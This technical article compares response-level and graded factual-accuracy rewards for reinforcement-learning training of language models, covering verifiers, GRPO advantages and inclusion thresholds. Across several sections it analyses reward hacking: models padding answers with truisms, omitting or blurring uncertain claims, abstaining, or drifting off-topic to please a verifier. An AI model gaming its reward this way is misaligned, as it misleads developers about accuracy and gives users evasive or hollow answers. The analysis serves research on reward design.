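# Response-level versus graded rewards for factual accuracy in language model training

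## How a language model is trained on a factuality score

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token at random with probabilities that depend on all the preceding text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This training doesn't enforce accuracy, so the resulting model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, an error called hallucination. One remedy is to train the model further with a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a checking system called the verifier scores the answers for accuracy, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward.

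There are two main ways to turn a fact-check into a reward. A response-level reward is 1 if the whole answer passes the check and 0 if any part of it fails. A graded reward rises with the share, or the number, of the answer's claims that pass. The two may differ in how accurate they make the model and in how much useful content its answers lose, since a model can also avoid errors by leaving things out or declining to answer. Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because most of them also change the verifier, the penalties or the evaluation metric.

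### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. The algorithm takes a prompt, say a question about a historical figure, from a training set.
2. The current model writes several answers. They differ, because the model picks its tokens at random.
3. The verifier gives each answer a score.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that set the probabilities) so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

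Training then moves on to the next prompt and eventually repeats the same prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the scoring step with a request for the sum of the primes below 20. A simple program extracts the final number from the answer and returns a 1 if it equals 77, the correct sum.

Left to itself, this loop will chase the score anywhere. Lambert's examples of runs that went off the rails include repeated text, sudden changes of language and a surplus of special characters. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that training started with. The aim of training then becomes:

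maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers written by π. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. An answer that has become ten times as probable as at the start contributes log 10, or about 2.3.

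The coefficient β sets how much that drift lowers the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains two models on a response-level reward, with β set to 0.001 for the larger and 0.003 for the smaller. On the formula as written, the tenfold change lowers the reward by 0.0023 when β is 0.001, which is negligible beside a reward of 1. It lowers the reward by 0.09 when β is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. (Implementations estimate the penalty token by token, so values of β from different papers are only roughly comparable.) According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still includes the penalty as of 2026, while many runs that train models to reason have dropped it, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit. A fact-check by another language model is much easier to exploit than a comparison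 with 77, which is a reason to keep the penalty here.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm that most of the relevant experiments use, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

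Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A separate rule limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose the model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four are right, the signs flip: the right answers get +0.58 each and the lone wrong one −1.73. Now take four long answers with graded scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the two middling answers get no push in either direction, however much of their content is true. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions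 vary.)

Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, doesn't change the formula's result, so the model still becomes more likely to give a poor answer if the other three are worse. If all four answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

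Basic GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a biography scores well despite one wrong date, the wrong date becomes more likely along with the rest of the biography. The algorithm can single out the wrong date only over many samples, where answers containing it score a little worse on average than answers without it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, whereas *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which trains on a graded reward, uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean without this division. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as Lambert explains, so the choice affects which questions the model learns most from.

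### Checking a long answer

No simple program can score a biography for factual accuracy. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and other annotators checked each fact against the English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT at the time scored 58 percent.

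Answers contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and checking each answer by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the work. A language model split the text into facts, a search tool fetched Wikipedia passages, and a model judged each fact against them. With the best variant for each system, the automatic score was within two percentage points of the human score. Those scores are averages over many biographies, though, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is less reliable on individual judgments. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of individual answers, so it depends on those less reliable judgments.

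Biographies are also an easy case, since nearly every sentence in them is checkable. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinion and comparisons. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the example of a model that likened the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape, which no encyclopedia will confirm. Their method, VeriScore, has three steps:

- **Extract.** A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state. It sees the neighbouring sentences too, so that it can replace "he" with a name.
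- **Retrieve.** Each claim goes to Google as a search query, which brings back up to ten results.
- **Judge.** A language model decides whether the results bear the claim out.

Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to those of an earlier method, SAFE, 93 percent of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same three-step procedure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

A claim is supported if the evidence confirms all of it. One model wrote that Indigenous women in Australia gained the full vote much later than others, and a search result gave the year as 1962, six decades after non-Indigenous women. A claim is contradicted if the evidence conflicts with some part of it. In Min and colleagues' sample, a chatbot wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. A claim is unsupported if the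 evidence doesn't confirm all of it, so contradicted claims are also unsupported. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which may well be true, but no search result mentioned it.

Annotators working for Song and colleagues labelled 320 claims and found 55 percent supported, 2.8 percent contradicted and about 42 percent inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported".

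The choice of which label counts as a failure matters a great deal when the reward falls to zero at the first failed claim. Suppose an answer has 20 claims and, unrealistically, that each fails independently at those rates. The chance that the answer contains no contradicted claim is a bit better than even, while the chance that it contains no unsupported claim is about one in 150,000.

Speed is the other practical constraint, because training needs a score for every sampled answer. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking 1,000 answers one after another would take more than a day. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the steps in parallel. Chen, Asai and colleagues skipped claim extraction, and their verifier checks the whole answer against the retrieved documents for contradictions in a single pass. Besides using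 different scoring rules, the two groups therefore treat a claim differently when the documents neither support nor contradict it, since it fails the first group's check but passes the second's.

### Precision, detail level and coverage

Once the verifier has labelled the claims, the answer can be scored in several ways. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Detail level is the number of supported claims. Coverage is the share of the information the question calls for that appears in the answer.

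An answer can easily score well on factuality and still be poor. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with 50 correct facts and no errors, and is far easier to write. Measuring detail level as well doesn't ensure that answers are useful. They imagine a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would score high on both precision and detail level even though its answers are useless. Min and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but describes how she lost her place in the succession without explaining how she regained it.

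Suppose a question calls for ten pieces of information, and consider four possible replies:

| Reply | Claims | Supported claims (detail level) | Factual precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Long, with some errors | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| The long reply without its six most doubtful claims | 14 | 14 | 100% | 70% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

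Readers usually want coverage, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because somebody has to know what a complete answer would contain. VeriScore approximates it with a recall score, which is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target K and capped at 1. It then combines recall with precision by taking their harmonic mean, F1@K. K is the median number of claims that models produce for that type of prompt, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot requests. A supported claim counts towards K even if the question did not call for it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore.

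### Omission, abstention and partly right answers

The third reply in the table shows omission, where the model answers the question but leaves out claims in which it has low confidence. Four of the six missing claims were wrong and two were right, so precision rose but some coverage was lost. This usually happens with omission, since a model's confidence only roughly tracks its accuracy. The fourth reply shows abstention, where the model declines to answer or responds "I don't know." On a short question, such as the year of a battle, abstention is the only cautious option, because the answer has no separate claims to leave out.

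Precision is undefined for an answer that makes no claims, as when a model declines a request. Min and colleagues leave such answers out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14 percent of their requests and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5 percent, so the two published scores are averages over somewhat different sets of people. Amatya and colleagues count an answer without claims as zero precision. Declining often can make a model look better under the first convention and worse under the second.

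For short questions, graders usually sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly, so it falls when the model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. For long answers, the term means the share of claims without support.

The reward is easy to choose for an arithmetic problem with a single final answer, but harder for a program. Lambert notes that a common method gives a program 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, while some developers give credit in proportion to the tests passed. A program that fails a test may be useless, but a biography with one wrong date among 35 correct statements is still mostly good. Min and colleagues designed their measure to capture this partial accuracy. In their opening example, one biography has 66.7 percent of its facts supported and another has 10 percent,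 but a rule that requires every fact to be supported gives both zero.

However, they were measuring finished models, and a crude measure can still be a good training signal. Chen, Asai and colleagues deliberately use a score that doesn't distinguish between those two biographies. They argue that partial credit lets an answer gain points through changes of style that mislead the verifier, and that an all-or-nothing score prevents most of this.

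## How the two kinds of reward are computed

### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their all-or-nothing score the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. For a prompt x and an answer y, with C(x, y) standing for the passages that a search brings back, the rule is:

r(x, y) = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between (x, y) and C(x, y), and 0 otherwise

Most of the effort goes into finding the passages, and much of it happens before training starts:

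1. GPT-4.1 goes through WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's models, and picks prompts whose recorded answers contain checkable facts.
2. For each prompt, a program sends the recorded answer to Google as a search query and saves up to ten of the resulting web pages. The researchers discard prompts with fewer than three pages.
3. During training, the model writes a new answer. A program splits the saved pages into chunks of 512 tokens and ranks them with BM25, a formula that favours passages sharing words, especially rare ones, with the query. The new answer serves as the query, and the program keeps the eight chunks that match it best.
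4. Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the two models in training, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the eight chunks in one pass. It returns a brief reason and a 0 or a 1.

The verifier's instructions list wrong dates, figures, names, causes, sequences and attributions as errors. They allow paraphrases, reasonable inferences, and background information that the documents neither mention nor contradict. Omissions don't lower an answer's reward, and an answer with no claims also gets a 1.

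This makes the reward looser than some descriptions of it suggest. According to the 2025 text of the paper, the score is one "only when the model's output is entirely factually correct". The abstract of the 2026 conference version describes the condition more exactly, as no factual contradictions with the retrieved evidence. A false claim passes if none of the eight chunks addresses it. This is most likely when the model brings up something that isn't in the recorded answer, because the saved pages come from a search for that answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues accept that the saved pages will miss some information, but expect them to expose most errors.

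In return, a failed search does little harm to training. If all eight chunks are irrelevant, every answer to the prompt gets a 1, and equal scores within a group provide no learning signal for GRPO. Under a rule that requires evidence to support each claim, the same failed search would cause true claims to be scored as failures.

Reading the answer in one pass also saves computation. For comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues built a version of VeriScore that uses the same Qwen3-32B and retrieves four chunks of 256 tokens for each claim. An answer with ten claims takes one call to extract the claims and ten to check them, with about 10,000 tokens of evidence. Binary RAR needs one call and about 4,000 tokens. Using four copies of the verifier on eight Nvidia H100 chips, the researchers report that Binary RAR processes answers two to four times as fast as claim-by-claim checking, depending on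 answer length. Each of their training steps scores 128 answers, eight for each of 16 prompts.

### Requiring support for everything

A stricter response-level rule gives a 1 only if the evidence confirms everything in the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, apply it claim by claim. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, splits each answer into claims and checks them against reference documents. The reward for a long answer is:

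f(y) = f_claim − 0.2 × p_format − 0.2 × p_density

Here f_claim is 1 if the documents support every claim and 0 otherwise. The format penalty p_format is 1 for garbled or repetitive text and 0 otherwise. The density penalty p_density is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for an answer with some additional relevant information, and 1 for a minimal answer. A minimal answer with no unsupported claims gets 0.8, while a rich answer with one unsupported claim gets 0. The lowest passing score, 0.6, is higher than the highest failing score. Wang and colleagues train without a KL penalty, so the density term is the main part of the reward that discourages very short answers.

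How often answers pass a rule this strict depends heavily on the evidence. Some of the training questions concern a long web text that the model can see, while the others are open questions written from search results that only the verifier sees. Before any training, Qwen3-4B's answers passed the all-claims test on 47 percent of questions in a benchmark that supplies a document. Only 5 percent of its biographies written from memory passed, although a different verifier checked those. When all the answers to a prompt fail, f_claim is 0 for each of them and their rewards differ only in the penalties. Training then favours the richest of the failed answers, even if it is not the most accurate.

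A later paper from the same group, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applies the rule to sentences. It defines G(y) as 1 if the judge finds no sentence unsupported or contradictory, and 0 otherwise. The judge looks for support in the supplied document if there is one, and in "reliable world knowledge" if there isn't.

### Rewards that give partial credit

If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, the simplest graded reward is plain precision, S/T, which Min and colleagues introduced to evaluate finished models. Chen, Asai and colleagues call it VeriScore and compare it with Binary RAR, and *Only Say What You Know* uses both rewards as baselines.

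Plain precision does not depend on whether a claim has anything to do with the question. In early experiments, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to give a large number of correct facts about immigration law. To discourage both this and very short answers, they combined three terms:

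R = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R_rel

An answer gets a reward of −1 instead if its reasoning and final text aren't inside the required tags. The verifier checks only the final text, so a false statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward.

The first term is smoothed precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that this also gives a higher score to the answer with more claims when two answers are equally precise. The term equals P × T/(T + 1), where P is plain precision and T is the number of claims. The incentive to add claims is strong for very short answers and almost gone for long ones. At perfect precision, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with eight claims scores 0.89 and one with 50 claims scores 0.98.

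Each additional supported claim also adds less to the detail term than the one before. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, an answer gains 0.15 by going from one supported claim to eight, but only about 0.015 by going from 43 to 50.

R_rel, the relevance term, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 if not. The judge is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It first writes its own answer to the question, then decides which of the two is better. The term covers general quality as well as relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for λ. Their main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. It therefore has no explicit detail term, and only the extra 1 in the denominator directly favours a longer list of true claims.

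To compute this during training, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use their faster version of VeriScore, which takes under five seconds per answer instead of two minutes. The original, by Song and colleagues, works largely in sequence. The faster version sends all the sentences to the claim extractor in one batch, runs the Google searches in parallel, and sends the claims to the verifier in another batch. It uses eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 32 H100 chips. The speedup comes mainly from this parallel processing on a lot of hardware, whereas Binary RAR gives the verifier less to read. For the final evaluation, Chen and Kulikov's team used the original VeriScore with its own checking models, partly to show that their model hadn't merely adapted to the verifier used in training.

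Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three more rewards to find out which features of Binary RAR matter:

- The share of claims not contradicted, (T − N)/T, where N is the number of contradicted claims. They call it conflict-only VeriScore.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier that computes Binary RAR. One clear contradiction puts an answer at 3 or 4, several put it at 0 to 2, and an answer whose stated facts are all accurate gets 8 to 10, however incomplete it is.
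- Plain precision with a pass mark of 0.5, which turns the score into a 0 or a 1.

The rating is only loosely graded. Its instructions describe it as the verifier's confidence that the answer is free of errors, so one clear mistake puts an answer at 3 or 4 whether it makes 10 claims or 50. The pass mark produces only zeros and ones, but it is not a response-level reward, because an answer can pass with nearly half its claims unsupported.

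The claim-based rewards described so far all reduce each verdict to pass or fail. *FARCA* (2026) instead keeps the verifier's degree of support for each claim, a number h between 0 and 1, and converts it to 2h − 1. A clearly supported claim scores close to +1, a clearly contradicted one close to −1, and a claim on which the evidence is neutral scores 0. The method also weights each score by its estimated reliability, which is based on how much the verdict depends on the key sentences of the evidence.

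### One answer under each rule

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The documents support eight, contradict one and don't mention one. An editor deletes the contradicted claim, then the unmentioned one, and finally all but one of the supported claims. The table gives the scores of the four versions, assuming that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the relevance judge prefers every version except the last to the starting model's answer.

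| Rule | All ten claims | Contradicted claim removed | Both bad claims removed | One supported claim left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every claim supported | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain precision, S/T | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of claims not contradicted | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain precision with a pass mark of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 3–4 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 8–10 |
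| Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed precision with relevance (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed precision with detail and relevance (λ = μ = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

Binary RAR reaches its maximum once the contradicted claim is removed, so it does not encourage the model to delete the unmentioned claim, whereas the rule that requires support for every claim does. Both rules give the same reward to the answer with eight true claims and the answer with one, and so does plain precision, even though it is a graded reward. Only the three rules based on smoothed precision penalise the loss of the other seven claims. Partial credit for accuracy therefore protects against very short answers only if the formula also depends on the number of claims.

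The sizes of the scores matter less than they appear to, because GRPO compares answers within a group. If the model had written these four versions in reply to one prompt, Binary RAR would give the ten-claim answer an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. Training would make the one-claim answer more likely by the same push as the eight-claim answer. Smoothed precision would give advantages of −0.01, +0.49, +1.11 and −1.59, in the order of the table. Here the strongest push is against the one-claim answer, and the ten-claim answer, with its contradicted claim, stays about as likely as before. (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, but the signs come out the same.)

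Plain precision also penalizes the two bad claims equally. Deleting either one raises the score from 0.80 to 0.89. A simple average of signed scores like those in *FARCA*, with +1 for supported, 0 for unmentioned and −1 for contradicted, starts at 0.70. Deleting the contradicted claim raises it to 0.89, while deleting the unmentioned one raises it only to 0.78.

### Three separate choices

Each of these rewards depends on three choices: how to combine the verdicts, whether a claim fails only when the evidence contradicts it or also when the evidence doesn't support it, and how much text the verifier judges at a time.

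| Reward | Combination | A part fails if it is | Verifier judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | All or nothing | Contradicted | Whole answer |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Rating | Contradicted | Whole answer |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | All or nothing, minus penalties | Unsupported | Claims |
| G(y) in Wang and colleagues, 2026 | All or nothing | Unsupported | Sentences |
| Plain precision | Share | Unsupported | Claims |
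| Share of claims not contradicted | Share | Contradicted | Claims |
| Plain precision with a pass mark | At least half | Unsupported | Claims |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Smoothed share, plus other terms | Unsupported | Claims |

All-or-nothing and graded scores can each be used with a strict or a lenient definition of failure. Developers can also mix the two ways of combining verdicts in a single formula. In one of their comparison rewards, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the precision term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues with the all-or-nothing G(y) and keep the other two terms, each weighted at 0.1. If each claim in the example stands in its own sentence, the four versions score 0.32, 0.32, 1.32 and 1.07. An answer with any unsupported sentence loses a full point, as under a response-level rule, but the answer with eight true claims now scores higher than the answer with one.

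The amount of text the verifier judges at a time depends more on the other choices. A single verdict on the whole answer can't show what share of the claims are true, so a developer who wants partial credit from such a verifier has to ask for something like a rating. Dividing the answer into parts also affects the two kinds of reward differently. Suppose the ten claims are spread over five sentences, two in each. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the answer fails whether the verifier checks claims or sentences. Under a graded rule, the share of sentences without a false claim is 0.80 if both false claims are in the same sentence and 0.60 if they are in different ones, although eight of the ten claims are true either way.

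Binary RAR differs from plain precision in three ways, so if it produces a better model, the cause could be the all-or-nothing score, the tolerance for claims that the documents don't mention, or the single reading of the whole answer. The additional rewards of Chen, Asai and colleagues narrow down the cause a little. Their rating uses the same verifier and evidence as Binary RAR but a different scale, so it is the closest of the three to a test of the scoring rule alone, even though a rating is not a share of claims. Their conflict-only score differs from plain precision only in what counts as a failure. None of the three gives a 1 when no extracted claim is contradicted and a 0 otherwise. Such a reward would differ from the conflict-only score only in how it combines the verdicts.

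These comparisons use plain precision, which also lacks the relevance term in the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They added that term because models trained on precision alone drifted away from the question.

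## What theory says about which claims to include

A precision reward gives a model an incentive to drift away from the question, because it rewards safe claims whether or not the reader needs them. To see which claims each reward favors, suppose a model could add one more claim to an answer and knows the probability p that the claim will pass the check. Suppose also that the verifier makes no mistakes. Adding the claim is worthwhile if it raises the expected score, which is the average score over many such cases. The rules below for F1 and for a fixed penalty per false claim have published derivations. The other rules and all the worked figures are elementary calculations from the definitions of the rewards.

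### The inclusion thresholds

If claims fail independently, the expected score under a response-level reward is the product of their chances of passing, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Adding a claim multiplies this by p, which is at most 1, so an uncertain claim never raises the expected score. A claim with a 90 percent chance of passing lowers it by a tenth. The loss is 0.095 for an answer that otherwise has a 95 percent chance of passing, but only 0.012 for one with a 12 percent chance, so the incentive to leave out uncertain claims is weakest in the answers most likely to fail. For Binary RAR, p is the chance that no retrieved passage contradicts the claim.

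Under plain precision, the expected score is the average of the claims' chances of being correct. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its own chance, p, exceeds the current average.

For smoothed precision, S/(T + 1), let M be the sum of the chances of the T claims already in the answer. The expected score is M/(T + 1), and adding a claim with chance p changes it to (M + p)/(T + 2). The expected score rises exactly when p exceeds its current value, M/(T + 1). The extra 1 in the denominator has the same effect as a claim that is certain to fail. If the existing claims average 0.90, the threshold is 0.45 for an answer with one claim and 0.88 for an answer with 50.

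A developer can also give 1 point for each true claim and subtract λ points for each false one. (This λ is the cost of an error, not the weight of the detail term in the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.) The new claim then adds p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Only Say What You Know* derives this rule for steps in a model's reasoning, and the algebra is the same for claims. The threshold is 0.50 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.90 for λ = 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) runs the same relation backwards for short questions: to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, charge t/(1 − t) for a mistake. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

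| Reward | A claim helps if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Response-level, independent claims | 1, so never |
| Plain precision, S/T | The average chance of the claims already there |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | The current expected score |
| 1 per true claim, −λ per false claim | λ/(1 + λ) |

Only the last threshold is the same for every answer. Under the precision rewards, adding a claim with a 0.85 chance of being true can raise the expected reward for a biography with many errors but lower it for one with few.

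These differences matter at realistic levels of accuracy. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5 percent at about 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500, mainly because the model had used up the facts on which it was most reliable. If facts are spread evenly through the text and the long biographies include everything in the short ones, the additional 400 words were about 89.5 percent accurate. Rewarding precision alone would favour stopping at 100 words. With λ = 3, the longer biography scores clearly higher, while with λ = 9 the extra text slightly lowers the score.

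A real model has only an estimate of p. *Only Say What You Know* shows that if the estimate is never off by more than ε, the expected loss per decision is at most (1 + λ)ε. An error of 0.05 can therefore lower the expected score by up to 0.1 points when λ is 1 and up to 0.5 when λ is 9. A trained model may also fail to follow the threshold that maximizes its expected reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stated the penalty t/(1 − t) in the prompt and drew a new t between 0 and 1 for every training example. In preliminary experiments, the model's refusal and error rates were about the same whatever t was.

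### A doubtful claim and a truism

Suppose an answer contains four independent claims, with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 of being true. The model could drop the fourth claim, or it could keep all four and add a truism with a 0.99 probability of being true.

| Reward | All four claims | Without the 0.6 claim | All four plus the truism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 0.462 | 0.770 | 0.457 |
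| Plain precision | 0.838 | 0.917 | 0.868 |
| Smoothed precision | 0.670 | 0.688 | 0.723 |
| Fixed cost, λ = 1 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 3.68 |
| Fixed cost, λ = 3 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| Fixed cost, λ = 9 | −2.50 | 0.50 | −1.60 |

Dropping the doubtful claim raises both the response-level reward and plain precision. Adding the truism raises only plain precision, because it makes the doubtful claim a smaller share of the response without making it more likely to be true. Five such truisms would raise precision to 0.922, slightly higher than dropping the claim would, but lower the response-level score to 0.439.

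Smoothed precision rises more when a response adds one truism than when it removes the doubtful claim. With a fixed penalty of 1 for a false claim, keeping the 0.6 claim still raises the expected reward. Adding the truism raises it under every fixed penalty in the table, because a nearly certain claim earns nearly a full point however uninformative it is.

*Core* (2024), a paper on measuring precision, describes this padding as either trivially true statements or repetitions and paraphrases of whatever is most likely to be true. For example, a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is a human gets perfect precision. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. A response-level reward needs this filter less, because repeating a claim can't raise the score.

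The model can also make the doubtful claim vaguer, for instance by giving a decade instead of a date. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a procedure that revises finished answers by replacing low-confidence claims with less specific ones in which the model has more confidence. Suppose a vaguer version raises the fourth claim's chance of being correct from 0.6 to 0.95. Plain precision becomes 0.925, slightly above the 0.917 for leaving the claim out. The response-level score rises from 0.462 to 0.731, still below the 0.770 for leaving it out. Neither reward reflects the lost detail, since a decade and an exact date each count as one claim.

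### Saying only the safest thing

Dropping the 0.6 claim is sensible, but neither reward gives the model a reason to stop there. An average can't exceed its largest member, and a product of chances can't exceed its smallest factor. If the model has to make at least one claim, both plain precision and the response-level reward are therefore highest when it makes only the claim it is surest of. In the example, the truism alone would score 0.99 under either rule. (An answer with no claims does better still under Binary RAR, which gives it a 1.)

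This conflicts with the lay summary of the 2026 version of the Binary RAR paper, in which Chen, Asai and colleagues write that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers." The reward on its own encourages both, and the same researchers saw overly short answers when the KL penalty was weak. Their claim holds better for padding, which an all-or-nothing score never rewards.

Smoothed precision has the opposite problem. Its threshold for including a claim is always below the average probability that the claims already in the answer are correct, so adding a truism that is as likely to be correct as the others always raises the expected score slightly.

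A developer using an all-or-nothing check can avoid one-line answers by setting a target pass rate instead of maximising it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) sets the share of answers that should be entirely correct, then removes the least certain claims until the answers reach that target. The paper reports gains in correctness of 20 to 50 percent with GPT-4, with most claims kept. In the four-claim example, a target of 75 percent means dropping the 0.6 claim and keeping the other three.

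### Counterweights

The KL penalty is the most general counterweight, since it resists any change from the starting model, including shortening and padding. Its strength depends on how unusual the new behaviour is, regardless of how much information the answer loses. Suppose the starting model gives a one-claim answer once in a thousand tries. Training it to do so every time incurs a penalty of at least β × log 1,000, or about 0.02 when β is 0.003. Moving from the four-claim answer to its safest claim raises the expected response-level score by 0.49, so in theory the penalty is far too weak to prevent the change. Yet Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a β of 0.003 kept answers informative and 0.001 did not. One possible reason is that they end training early if a checkpoint loses more than 10 percent on any benchmark of general ability, so the model may never get near the optimum.

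A detail term lowers the threshold for adding claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use log(1 + S). For an answer with 30 claims and an expected smoothed precision of 0.80, adding this term with a weight of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.71, while a weight of 0.01 lowers it only to 0.79. The term discourages one-line answers, but it rewards a truism as much as a useful fact. In their experiments, adding it without a relevance term led to more general statements that had little to do with the question.

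Their relevance term, worth 0.1 in their main model, discourages padding because it depends on the whole answer. Suppose the judge accepts the answer without padding and rejects it with padding. In the four-claim example, adding three truisms would still increase the total reward, because they raise smoothed precision by 0.12, more than the 0.1 lost. In an answer with 30 claims that average 0.80, it would take 27 truisms to make up for that loss. The same term would do little to stop a response-level reward from favoring a single safe claim. The safest of the four claims scores 0.95 on its own even if the judge rejects it, while the full answer scores 0.56 with the judge's approval.

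Coverage can enter the reward as a count of claims or as a check against what the question calls for. F1@K, the measure from VeriScore, counts supported claims, including truisms, towards a target K. As long as the number of supported claims stays within K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), or twice the smoothed precision with K in place of the 1. Adding a claim then helps if p exceeds half the current expected F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved the corresponding rule for classifiers, where the best cutoff is half the highest achievable F1. With K = 10, the three better claims in the example have an F1 of 0.42, so adding a claim helps if its p is above 0.21. The threshold can never exceed 0.5 and falls as F1 falls, so a weak answer can gain from claims that are probably false. The paper also shows that a classifier that can't tell cases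 apart maximises F1 by labelling everything positive. A model that can't tell its good claims from its bad ones would likewise do best to include them all, up to the target.

Checking an answer's content against the question removes the reward for truisms. Wang and colleagues (2026) note that their all-or-nothing reward doesn't encourage a model to cover more of what the user asked for, and they test two ways of adding a coverage score based on a rubric for each question. The gated version gives coverage credit only to answers that pass the factual check, while the additive version also gives it to answers that fail.

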